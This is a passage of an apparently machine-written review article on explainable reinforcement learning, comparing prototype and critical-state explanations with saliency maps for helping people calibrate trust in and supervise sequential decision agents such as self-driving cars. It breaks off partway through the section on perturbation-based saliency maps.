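# Example-Based Explanations Versus Saliency Maps for Trust Calibration and Task Performance with Sequential Decision Agents

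## The three conditions compared and what calibrated trust means

Explanations of sequential decision agents are meant to help people oversee systems that act step by step, such as self-driving cars. A driver supervising such a car must decide from moment to moment whether to let it drive or take the controls. Taking over too late can cause a crash, while taking over at every doubt loses most of the benefit of automation. The decision is hard partly because the software that plans the car's path is often a deep neural network, a large learned function whose workings the driver cannot inspect. Kenny (2024), in work on a real self-driving car, says this opacity is why drivers find it difficult to anticipate failures.

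An example-based explanation shows a person situations that the agent has met or treats as similar to the current one. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the agent's output. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) compared agents built around prototypes, which are representative situations that each stand for a type of action, with standard interpretability methods and with agents that came with no explanation. They reported that prototypes led to better trust calibration and task performance. How much this result means depends on how one defines calibrated trust and performance, and researchers define both in several ways.

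### Agents and the difficulty of supervising them

Most agents in this field are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The state is the agent's situation at one step, as its inputs describe it. In a video game, it is often just the image on the screen. The action is what the agent does next, such as steering left. The policy is the learned rule that turns each state into an action. Reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over a whole run. A rollout is a sequence of states and actions produced by running the policy.

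An agent's reward shapes all of its behavior, but an observer does not see the reward. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents on the arcade game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent earned a point for every dot it ate. Another earned points for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible. A third earned half a point for each time step it stayed alive, and the last lost half a point for each time step, which made a quick death its best strategy. All four could make the same moves, and someone who saw one turn left at a junction would learn little about its reward.

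That observer also could not easily say whether the turn was right. In a single-decision task, such as labelling photographs, each case is independent and has a correct answer that a supervisor can check. Towers and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no such labelled answers. A car can pull out around a parked van early or late, and either can be fine. Whether an early move was a mistake may depend on what the car does three seconds later.

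Errors also compound in sequential tasks, unlike in image classification, where mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect the next. A car that takes one bend too wide enters the next from a position it may seldom have met in training, where its policy may be worse. John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on trust in automation describes a similar case, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground, presumably without any one minute looking much worse than the one before.

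The time an explanation takes to read also matters. A driver has perhaps a second or two to act on a doubt, so an explanation that takes ten seconds to read comes too late. Experiments often leave out this time pressure. In Towers and colleagues' online survey, for instance, participants had unlimited time to answer questions about frozen moments of play, though a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

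### What a participant sees

In the example condition of that Ms. Pacman survey, participants saw the current screen and a video that started at a similar moment in the agent's training and showed what the agent did next. Prototypes are a more compact version of the same idea. Instead of searching the whole training record for a match, designers choose a small set of situations, such as one typical moment for accelerating and one for turning. Kenny and colleagues used hand-picked prototypes, whereas *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an automatic way to pick them for a car-racing game. Some agents also use the prototypes to compute their actions.

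Researchers have studied examples for longer in single-decision tasks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, asked 33 people to act as assistant botanists. Each saw a leaf, a classifier's suggestion for its species, and training leaves that the classifier represented as close to it, including some from other species. If a leaf of another species looked just like the one being identified, this suggested that the classifier might be wrong. Similarly, a driver who sees that the nearest prototype looks nothing like the road ahead could suspect that the agent might be wrong.

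A saliency map directs the participant's attention to the agent's current state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual format as a heat map laid over the image that serves as the agent's state, to mark the pixels that mattered most for the decision. In Ms. Pacman, the map might highlight a ghost or a row of dots. Saliency maps are the visual form of attribution methods, which assign each part of an input a share of responsibility for an output. Programs compute them by altering the input, tracing gradients through the network or reading its attention weights.

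In the black-box condition, the participant sees the same situation or behaviour but gets no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend including this condition in every study, because without it researchers can't tell whether people were close to guessing or leaned towards certain answers from the start. They also suggest a variant in which participants get a plain sentence stating the agent's next action. Comparing a heat map with this variant shows whether the heat map adds much beyond stating the action.

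A study may need both a black-box group and a group that works without any AI. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that the unaided baseline matters because someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may have given in to it or may have been about to make the same mistake alone. The final answer is the same in both cases.

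The conditions differ in scope as well as format. A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) lists saliency maps among the local methods. Its global method is the strategy summary, a set of clips showing the agent in selected states. These might be critical states, where the choice of action affects the outcome much more than usual. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes selecting situations where the agent is highly confident, which can indicate its capabilities, or indecisive, which can show its limits. Prototypes are partly global and partly local, because the whole set gives a rough picture of the policy and the match between the current state and one prototype explains a single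 decision.

Local explanations appeal to supervisors because they address the case being judged. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, reason that when no feature of a case stands out as a strong reason for the output, the explanation looks ambivalent, which should put the person on guard. This argument is weaker for an agent that acts over many steps, because the agent may change its plans as the situation changes, and a map of what influenced one action carries little information about the plan. In the Ms. Pacman survey, the video showed a stretch of future behaviour, while the heat map concerned only the next move. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the examples or from the longer view.

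### Trust and reliance

In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the agent's decision, overriding it or taking control. They link the two with a model borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

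Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people rely on automation. A driver may distrust the car's handling of a junction but not intervene because the car has already passed it. An experiment that records only behaviour would count that driver as trusting.

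Asking people directly how much they trust a system can also be misleading. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments on image classification, with 61 participants in a laboratory and 70 online, in which the quality of mock AI advice dropped sharply partway through. Reported trust rose after the drop, although the researchers had expected it to fall, and reported distrust fell. A single rating on a seven-point scale is a crude measure, and participants made separate decisions rather than working on a continuous task. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a rise in reported trust as a sign that people understand a system better.

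Yang and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence in their leaf experiment. Participants chose whether to follow each suggestion, and they could move a "trust meter" between −100 and +100 at any time. Yang and colleagues classified the choices in a two-by-two scheme. Following a correct suggestion or refusing an incorrect one is appropriate, following an incorrect suggestion is over-reliance, and refusing a correct one is under-reliance. They call the two errors overtrust and undertrust, although they counted behaviour. Lee and See give a real example of each. Pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft, while paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost the potential benefits.

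Casolin and colleagues favour measures that start from the person's own unaided decision. One, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed, is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Its counterpart is how often the person keeps their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. These measures work well for advice on separate cases. They are harder to apply to driving, because a different first choice by the person would have put the car in a different position on the road, and the AI's next action would then have been a response to a different situation.

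### Measuring calibration

In *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus (2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and actual performance. Lee and See divide this into three properties. Calibration is the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capability, resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and temporal specificity is how closely it follows changes from moment to moment. A driver who correctly believes that a car handles 95% of junctions safely has the right overall level of trust, but may not know which junctions make up the other 5%, where the driver should step in.

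Zhang and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean the ability to judge, case by case, when to trust a system and when to distrust it, which is the sense that matters to a supervisor. They stress that calibrating trust is a different aim from raising it. Showing people a system's high average accuracy may lead them to accept more of its output without helping them tell good output from bad. Usage elsewhere is loose. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites a review by Mehrotra and colleagues, which found that 75% of articles on appropriate trust did not define it or related concepts.

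Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the study of faint sights and sounds, offers a way to measure the case-by-case ability separately from a person's general readiness to trust. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Imagine that every situation gives the supervisor some feeling of how safe the agent is. Situations in which the agent will succeed feel safer on average than those in which it will fail, but the two ranges overlap. The supervisor trusts the agent whenever the feeling passes a certain threshold. The measure of discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations:

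d′ = z(share of successes trusted) − z(share of failures trusted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. It gives 0 for a share of one half, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who trusts successes and failures equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they trust everything or almost nothing.

Take three invented groups who judge the same 20 situations. The agent succeeds in 10 of them and fails in the other 10.

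| Group | Successes trusted | Failures trusted | Failures caught | Correct judgements | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 12 of 20 | 0.76 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 | 15 of 20 | 1.37 |
| C | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 | 13 of 20 | 0.78 |

For group A, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.7) is 0.524, so d′ is about 0.76. For group B, the two values are 0.842 and −0.524, so d′ is about 1.37. For group C, they are 0.524 and −0.253, so d′ is about 0.78.

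Groups A and C have almost the same d′, so the people in group C were hardly better at telling a coming failure from a coming success. They caught twice as many failures because they trusted the agent less overall, in 11 situations out of 20 compared with group A's 16. They also rejected three good runs, while group A rejected one. An experimenter who counted only the failures caught would miss this and report a large improvement. A stern warning at the start of the session might have had the same effect as the explanation group C saw.

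Groups B and C each trusted the agent in 11 of 20 situations, so their average level of trust was close to the agent's true success rate of one half. But group B accepted more of the successes and fewer of the failures than group C did. If the three groups had seen different explanations, only group B's result would be evidence that an explanation had helped people see when the agent would fail.

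A companion statistic, usually written c, measures the general readiness to trust. It is the negative of the average of the two z values, so a negative c indicates a leaning towards acceptance. Group A scores about −0.90, while B and C score −0.16 and −0.14.

Real figures can be much lower than these invented ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on separate decisions, such as skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement and was right, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases, and so followed the bad advice in about 20%. Putting these pooled rates into the formulas gives a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people were poor at telling good advice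 from bad and markedly preferred their own first view. Berger and colleagues estimated both quantities for each dataset and likewise conclude that people discriminate too poorly and rely on the advice too little.

If a group trusted all ten successes, z would be infinite, so researchers commonly enter 9.5 out of 10 instead. d′ is also unstable in small samples. If group A had trusted six failures instead of seven, its score would have risen from 0.76 to 1.03. The formula also assumes that feelings of safety vary equally for successes and failures, which may not be true. The share of correct judgements is easier to understand, but it mixes discrimination with readiness to trust and is hard to interpret when the agent rarely fails.

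### What task performance can mean

Studies of agents use "task performance" to mean at least four different things, and a person can do well at one and badly at another.

The most common task is to predict the agent's next action, which is easy to set up and score because the experimenter only has to run the policy and see what it does. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, two groups of 25 people tried to predict the decisions of a car-racing agent, both in situations like those it was trained on (in-distribution) and in situations unlike them (out-of-distribution). Gyevnar and Towers see these predictions as limited evidence. Agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so one correct prediction covers very little of the run. Some actions are also easy to guess, such as a car continuing straight on a straight road.

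Predicting failure is closer to what a supervisor needs than predicting the next action. The 270 participants in *xSRL* (2024) first watched three videos of an agent that had to reach a goal safely. The agent succeeded in one, failed under an attack on the system in another, and succeeded under attack after a safety repair in the last. Participants later predicted whether an agent would reach its goal safely, with the help of local explanations, global explanations or both. Their answers can be sorted into trusted successes and trusted failures, as d′ requires. Next-action predictions can't be sorted this way, because a driver may correctly predict that the car will brake and still misjudge whether it will stop in time.

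Identifying the agent's goal involves a longer stretch of behaviour. Towers and colleagues asked people which of the four Ms. Pacman rewards an agent had trained on. This question has a definite answer because the experimenters set the reward. The skill is useful to a developer who suspects that training has produced the wrong behaviour, but less directly useful to a driver, who generally knows where the car is meant to go and wants to know whether it will get there. Gyevnar and Towers also propose an intermediate question about the agent's sub-goal over its next few actions, but they know of no objective way to establish the true sub-goal.

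The last kind of performance is what the person and agent achieve together, such as puzzles solved, points scored or collisions avoided. Gyevnar and Towers cite an experiment by Puri and colleagues in which people solved chess puzzles with explanations from a supporting agent. An employer or a road-safety authority would ultimately care about these joint results, which are generally easy to measure. They are also the hardest to attribute to an explanation, because a capable agent can score highly even if its supervisor understands nothing about it and never intervenes.

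## The case for prototypes and other examples

People often judge a new situation by comparing it with ones they already know. A driving instructor who has watched a learner handle twenty roundabouts can roughly predict how the next one will go, and pays closer attention when the learner reaches a level crossing for the first time. Supporters of example-based explanation want the supervisor of an artificial agent to be able to do the same. If the agent chooses its actions by measuring how close the current state is to a few known situations, the supervisor can treat a poor match as a signal to get ready to take over.

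For a prototype to explain an agent's action, the likeness that the supervisor sees between the prototype and the current state must be what produced the action. Many explanations come from a separate program that runs after the agent has acted, and they may not match the real cause. Kenny and colleagues tried to avoid this mismatch with an agent that is "forced to use human-friendly prototypes in its decisions". Their Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, must compare the state with its prototypes to produce an action.

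Supporters also think that examples are easier to understand than other formats. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang contrast prototypes with concept-based explanations, which describe a decision in general terms such as "sharp bend". Someone usually has to list the concepts beforehand or label data with them, whereas a person who sees an example can reason by direct analogy. They make a similar criticism of decision trees, which turn a policy into a flow chart of simple questions. A tree can work when the state consists of a few numbers, but it scales badly to images.

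### How PW-Net computes an action

Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (2023), set out the calculation in full. PW-Net starts from an agent that has already learned its task. Most layers of the agent's network form an encoder, which turns the state s into a list of numbers z, and a final layer turns z into an action through a weighted sum. PW-Net keeps the encoder exactly as it was and discards the final layer. Its first step is therefore the same as the original agent's:

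z = f(s)

PW-Net then transforms z separately for each prototype. With i standing for an action and j for one of that action's prototypes, a small learned function h gives

z_ij = h_ij(z)

Separate transformations let each comparison depend on different features of the scene. For example, the curve of the road could strongly affect the comparison with a left-turn prototype but barely affect the one with an acceleration prototype.

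The next step measures the distance d between each transformed state and the stored prototype, and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and the logarithm is natural. A perfect match then scores about 9.21. A squared distance of 0.1 gives log(1.1 / 0.1001), about 2.40, and a squared distance of 2 gives log(3 / 2.0001), about 0.41. At a squared distance of 10, the score is about 0.10. Because the score drops steeply near the prototype, close matches dominate the choice of action.

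Finally, PW-Net multiplies the scores by fixed weights W′ and adds them up to get the output for each action:

a_i = Σ_j W′_ij × similarity_ij

The designers set these weights by hand to tie each prototype to the action it stands for. Suppose a steering output has a weight of −1 for a left-turn prototype and +1 for a right-turn prototype. If the current state lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from the left-turn prototype and 2 from the right-turn prototype, the output is 0.41 − 2.40 = −1.99, a firm left turn that the supervisor can trace to one picture. Several prototypes can also contribute at once. In an example from Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of the notes accompanying the code, a car's state is most similar to the prototypes for turning left and accelerating, and the two high scores together produce the action.

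PW-Net does not stop or raise an alarm when the state is far from every prototype. If both squared distances in the steering example were 10, the two scores would cancel and the car would go straight, which might be the worst thing to do. The low scores are available, but a person still has to notice the poor match and act on it.

Training adjusts only the transformations h. The designers run the original agent, record its states and actions, and tune h until PW-Net's outputs match the recorded actions as closely as possible, a process called distillation. Because PW-Net learns to imitate the original agent, it will probably make most of the same mistakes. Its purpose is to make failures easier to foresee, not less frequent.

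PW-Net's explanations are faithful only in a limited sense. The similarity scores produce the action, but the encoder and learned transformations behind those scores remain opaque. A supervisor can therefore learn that the agent treated a scene as similar to a left turn, but not why it did so.

### The effect on reward

An explainable agent still needs to perform its task well. Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net does not worsen performance relative to black-box agents, and Borzillo and colleagues' results for two video games mostly agree. In Car Racing, where the agent earns reward for getting round a track quickly without leaving the road, PW-Net averaged 218.57 and the original agent 218.41. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, PW-Net averaged 10.72 and the original 11.94. That loss of about a tenth is small, but it is several times larger than the variation between repeated runs,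 so "does not worsen" slightly overstates the result for Pong.

PW-Net chose the same move as the original Pong agent about 89% of the time. Its prototypes explain its own moves and not necessarily those of the agent it copies. A company that wanted its supervisors to benefit from the prototypes would have to put PW-Net in control.

Vamshi and Yang added four tasks in which the state is a list of physical measurements instead of an image. PW-Net scored 308 on a walking-robot task, where the original agent scored 312, and 216 on a moon-landing game, where the original scored 215. It did at least as well as the original on the other two tasks, making a simulated body stand up and swinging a jointed pendulum upwards. Using well-chosen prototypes therefore seems to reduce performance little, if at all, at least in simulated tasks of this size.

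### Letting a program choose the prototypes

Choosing prototypes by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, and it is hardly possible for some agents. The simulated body that stands up has 17 continuous controls, and few people could pick a typical moment for each. Several researchers have therefore tried to automate the choice.

Letting training adjust the prototypes along with the rest of the network works badly. A learned prototype is a point in the network's internal space that may not correspond to any real situation, so designers have to replace it with the nearest recorded state before they can show it to anyone. Borzillo and colleagues compared two simple versions of this approach with PW-Net and with their own design, Shared-PW-Net.

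| Agent | Car Racing reward | Pong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 218.41 | 11.94 |
| PW-Net with hand-picked prototypes | 218.57 | 10.72 |
| Learned prototypes, replaced by real states once, at the end | 112.05 | 8.85 |
| Learned prototypes, replaced by real states repeatedly during training | 111.97 | 9.97 |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 13.03 |

Both simple versions lost about half the reward in Car Racing. They also learned the final weights and used a single transformation for all prototypes, so the learned prototypes may not be the only reason for the lower reward.

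Shared-PW-Net recovers the reward by starting from better prototypes and allowing actions to share them. Borzillo and colleagues group the states in which the original agent took a given action and use the centre of each group as a starting prototype. Each action has a few slots, and training gradually commits each slot to one prototype from a common pool, with a penalty when two of an action's slots hold the same prototype. In one trained network with six prototypes, two pictures of right-hand bends were prototypes for both steering and braking. This makes sense because cars slow down for bends, but a driver who saw that the current road matched one of those pictures could not tell from the match alone which action to expect. Borzillo and colleagues measured rewards and did not test whether people found the prototypes useful.

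Vamshi and Yang choose prototypes separately from training PW-Net. They run the trained agent and record each encoded state with its action. If the agent's controls are continuous, they label the state with the most prominent action, such as braking or steering left. A small network then learns to map the encoded states into a new space. Its training pulls states with the same label towards a shared reference point and pushes the others away, while keeping states close together if they lie on the same locally flat patch of the data. After this training, they take the recorded state nearest to each reference point as the prototype for that action, so each action has one prototype drawn from a situation the agent has actually met. These prototypes then go into a PW-Net and stay fixed.

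The resulting agents matched or slightly beat PW-Net on all six tasks. A cruder method, which used the centres of clusters of states as prototypes, failed badly. It scored −1.56 in Car Racing, where the original agent scored 219.56, and −19.47 in Pong, where losing every point gives −21. Vamshi and Yang say they changed only the way of choosing prototypes, so this failure is useful evidence about faithfulness. If the prototypes were only illustrations added after the decision, replacing them with bad ones would not change how the agent acts.

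Reward does not measure whether a prototype makes sense to people, however. Vamshi and Yang asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each Car Racing prototype represented its action. Participants rated the automatic and hand-picked prototypes about equally for acceleration, and the hand-picked ones slightly higher for the other actions. Vamshi and Yang call the differences marginal and conclude that their method is comparably interpretable. They extend this conclusion to tasks too complex for people to choose prototypes, but they tested people only on Car Racing, which they picked because non-experts can easily understand driving.

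### Whether prototypes help people foresee failures

The claim that prototypes beat other explanations comes from a user study that Kenny and colleagues summarise in one sentence of their abstract. The abstract does not name the "standard interpretability approaches" in the comparison, so they may not have included saliency maps, and it gives no number of participants, effect size or statistical test. According to Vamshi and Yang, the study showed that hand-picked prototypes helped people predict both the agent's successes and its failures.

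Vamshi and Yang then tested automatically chosen prototypes with their two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes as a general explanation of the car's policy. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations to finish the track as fast as possible, and that no explanation was available. Everyone saw the same 20 scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely in each. The car handled all ten scenes from the ordinary track but failed in all ten from a modified track with new types of road and red obstacles.

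The two groups gave similar ratings on the ordinary track. In the scenes where the car failed, people who had seen prototypes rated its safety more accurately, while the black-box group tended to overestimate it. We would expect this pattern if the prototypes helped people tell safe scenes from unsafe ones. If the prototypes had only made people more suspicious, ratings of the safe scenes should also have fallen, unless those scenes looked so safe that even a suspicious person would have trusted the car. The prototypes did not raise people's overall confidence, but calibration can improve without such an increase.

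Vamshi and Yang give no significance test or effect size for these ratings, and with 25 people in each group, some or all of the difference could be due to chance. They also had no saliency group, so their result cannot show whether prototypes work better than heat maps. Every failing scene also looked different from the ordinary track, so pictures of that track might have helped people spot the novelty even if the agent had never used them to choose an action.

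A third group that saw ordinary frames picked at random would have helped separate these possibilities. If random frames had worked just as well, the benefit would have come from seeing the usual track, and choosing prototypes carefully would have added little. Earlier research on a different kind of example did include such a group.

### Critical states

Prototypes show typical moments, which can reveal little about danger. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that a supervisor cannot check what an agent would do in every state but could check the few critical states where the choice of action matters most. They think this is more useful than a summary of past performance, such as a million miles without an accident.

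To find critical states, Huang and colleagues use the action-value function Q(s, a), which many agents learn during training. It estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. A state is critical when the best action is much better than the average action:

max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

Here |A| is the number of possible actions and t is a threshold that the researchers choose. For example, a car might be able to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. On an empty road, the values of these actions might be 50, 51 and 52. The best is 52 and the average is 51, so the gap is 1. If the car ahead is braking hard, the values might be 40, −60 and −100. The best is then 40 and the average is −40, so the gap is 80. With a threshold of 20, only the second situation counts as critical.

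Huang and colleagues also give a simpler definition, under which a state is critical when the agent strongly prefers a few actions, but they found the value-based version more reliable in practice. Both versions require an agent that is decisive only where the choice matters. An agent trained only to maximise reward may make one firm choice in every state, so Huang and colleagues use a training method that also rewards the agent for acting randomly. They recommend critical states for agents trained this way, which leaves out many others. The method needs only the agent's outputs, so it does not require a special design like PW-Net's.

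Critical states reflect the agent's estimate of what is important, which can be wrong. In one illustration, a self-driving car treats three situations as critical: a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing. A passenger might see that stopping at an empty crossing is a mistake and decline to ride. Another might accept the car but notice that none of the examples shows a jaywalker, and so be ready to brake for one. People supervising an agent can therefore learn from missing examples as well as from those shown.

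#### The Pong study

To test whether people draw these conclusions, Huang and colleagues first ran an experiment with Pong and 72 online participants. They put together five sets of states by hand, rather than using a real agent's critical states, so that each set contained at most one known error. One set was correct, and another was missing a critical state. Two included a state that was not critical, with the error more obvious in one than in the other. The last showed the paddle making a wrong move in a critical state. A sixth group of participants saw no examples and read only that the policy wins 95% of its games. Participants then looked at six moments of play and said whether they would take control in each.

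Compared with people who saw the correct set, those who saw a wrong move trusted the agent less, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for all three ratings). They were also more likely to take control in two of the six moments. Missing or superfluous critical states did not significantly lower any of the ratings. They seemed to make people somewhat more likely to take control in the two moments that mattered most, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

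This counts against the idea that people will learn from what is missing from the examples. Participants readily noticed an agent doing something wrong, but an agent may be more dangerous if its examples all look fine because it does not recognise a certain danger. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may have given the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. With about 12 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

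People also took control more often than they needed to. Almost half of those who had seen the correct set still chose to take control in a critical moment, even though they had watched the agent handle a similar one. They seemed less inclined to do so than those who had read only the win rate. Since nobody was playing, taking control had no downside for participants, which may have made them cautious.

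#### The driving study

The main experiment used trained agents on a simulated motorway, where the agent could only steer and had to pass slower cars. Huang and colleagues trained one policy for 10,000 iterations and another for only 3,000. The better policy crashed about once every 700 time steps and the worse one about once every 640. These rates were close partly because some crashes were unavoidable, and they did not show that the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had learned to handle.

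Huang and colleagues split the 60 participants evenly into three groups, which learned about both policies in different ways. One group watched each policy drive for a minute, another saw what it did in random states, and the last saw ten of its critical states. To avoid showing near-identical scenes, the researchers took the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded steps, sorted these into ten clusters and used the most critical state from each. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic scenes, seven of which were critical.

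Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made a significant distinction. The group shown random states also saw examples of the agent's behaviour, and only the selection differed, so showing people some examples was not enough to help them distinguish the policies.

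Self-reported trust gave a less clear result. People who had seen critical states tended to rate the better policy higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only their ratings of how far they agreed with the policy about which states were critical differed significantly (p = 0.01). Participants could have noticed that two of the worse policy's ten critical states were not really critical, and that its examples were easier scenes on average. They may have used these clues when deciding whether to take over without much changing their general opinion of the agent. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, although the reliance here was only hypothetical.

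The study shows that critical states can help people choose between two agents, but it shows less clearly that they help people tell when a single agent will fail. Across the critical scenes, participants who had seen critical states were more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one, but Huang and colleagues do not report a separate test of whether these participants identified the scenes in which the worse policy would fail. They were also less inclined than the other two groups to take over from either policy, which may have been justified or may have led them to trust the agents in scenes where they should have intervened.

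The choice of examples also mattered in more recent work on learning agents. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes a controlled study in which people gave feedback to an agent in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, and then compared its policy before and after the update. Some saw no demonstration. Others saw the two policies in the same setting as before, in a random setting, or in a setting chosen to bring out informative differences between them. Demonstrations in the chosen setting significantly improved people's ability to tell whether the update had helped or harmed the agent, and reduced their tendency to assume that their own feedback had helped. This makes it more plausible that Huang and colleagues' result extends beyond one driving simulator. Examples can also be chosen for their similarity to the current moment, as Towers and colleagues did with training videos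 of Ms. Pacman.

### When people and networks see different likenesses

A supervising driver compares the road ahead with a prototype by eye, while PW-Net compares two lists of numbers that have passed through an encoder and a learned transformation, so the two comparisons may disagree. A tunnel entrance might look to the driver like none of the prototypes, while the encoder places it close to an ordinary straight road and the car drives through without trouble. The driver would then take over for no reason. The more dangerous error is failing to take over when needed, which could happen if a scene looks familiar to the driver but lies far from every prototype in the network's space, perhaps because of glare that a person would ignore.

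Sequential tasks make disagreement more likely, because the right action can be the same in scenes that look very different. For example, a car should slow down for both a sharp bend and a stopped van. *ProtoX*, another method that explains an agent through prototypes, therefore distinguishes visual similarity from scenario similarity, which is meant to explain why an agent takes the same action in visually different states. A prototype chosen for its scenario may work well for the agent but puzzle a person who expects it to look like the current scene.

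A single picture does not show everything that matters to the agent. A still image from Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so Borzillo and colleagues describe each Pong prototype with four consecutive frames. In the four tasks that Vamshi and Yang added, the state is a list of measurements such as positions and speeds, and a person could hardly tell at a glance whether two such lists are alike.

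A similar objection applies to critical states. To work out which dangers an agent has failed to recognise, the supervisor has to guess which unseen states the agent would treat like the ones shown. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens the user considerably, and the user also needs to know the task well. This burden may partly explain why their Pong players reacted so weakly to missing critical states.

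Research on image classifiers gives the objection some support. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users found only 27% of one method's prototypes and 20% of another's fully useful for identifying a class. Showing several example images for each prototype may partly address the problem. Users in *This Looks Like Those* (2023) did no better than chance with a standard prototype method, at 51.5% correct, but reached 62.1% with the additional images. A single picture of a left-hand bend beside a row of trees could stand for the bend or for the trees, but several images let a person see what they have in common.

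Designers of driving agents could do the same, or show the agent's similarity scores next to the pictures so that drivers can see when the agent's comparison differs from their own. Adding more prototypes to the agent itself is riskier. When Vamshi and Yang increased the number, the walking robot's reward rose and then levelled off, but the Pong agent's reward eventually fell. Huang and colleagues propose studying how people generalise from the examples they see, and then showing extra states that correct their mistaken guesses. Kenny's later work on a real self-driving car uses named concepts, so the driver doesn't have to compare pictures.

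A direct test would be to ask people which prototype a scene most resembles and compare their answers with the agent's scores. Vamshi and Yang did not do this, so the people in their study may have recognised the failing scenes using a different standard of likeness from the agent's. Such recognition would still be useful when the danger is as visible as a red obstacle on the road, but it would help little when the agent is about to fail in a scene that looks normal.

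## The case for saliency maps

Supporters of saliency maps think that showing what an agent is using at a given moment could warn its supervisor of a problem even when the scene looks normal. If a car's steering depended on a billboard instead of the lane markings, the road could look like the examples the supervisor had already seen, but a heat map would highlight the billboard.

Saliency maps are also easier to add to an agent than prototypes. PW-Net needs further training and chosen examples, whereas many saliency methods only feed images to the agent and read its outputs. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, call this the major advantage of such methods because it lets them work on any agent without adjustment. The map also explains the original agent rather than an imitation of it.

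### How perturbation saliency works

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) measures how much an agent's output would change if one part of the screen were harder to see. The agent's network takes the current frame and a memory of earlier frames, and produces one number, called a logit, for each action. The logits determine how likely the agent is to take each action.

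A program first records the logits for the original frame. It then blurs a small round patch, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the network again. The patch's score is half the sum of the squared changes:

S = ½ Σ_a (u_a − u′_a)²

Here u_a is the logit of action a for the original frame and u′_a is its logit for the blurred one. The program repeats this for patches centred five pixels apart, which takes 256 runs for an 80-by-80-pixel image. It then stretches the grid of scores over the full screen and displays the scores as colour.

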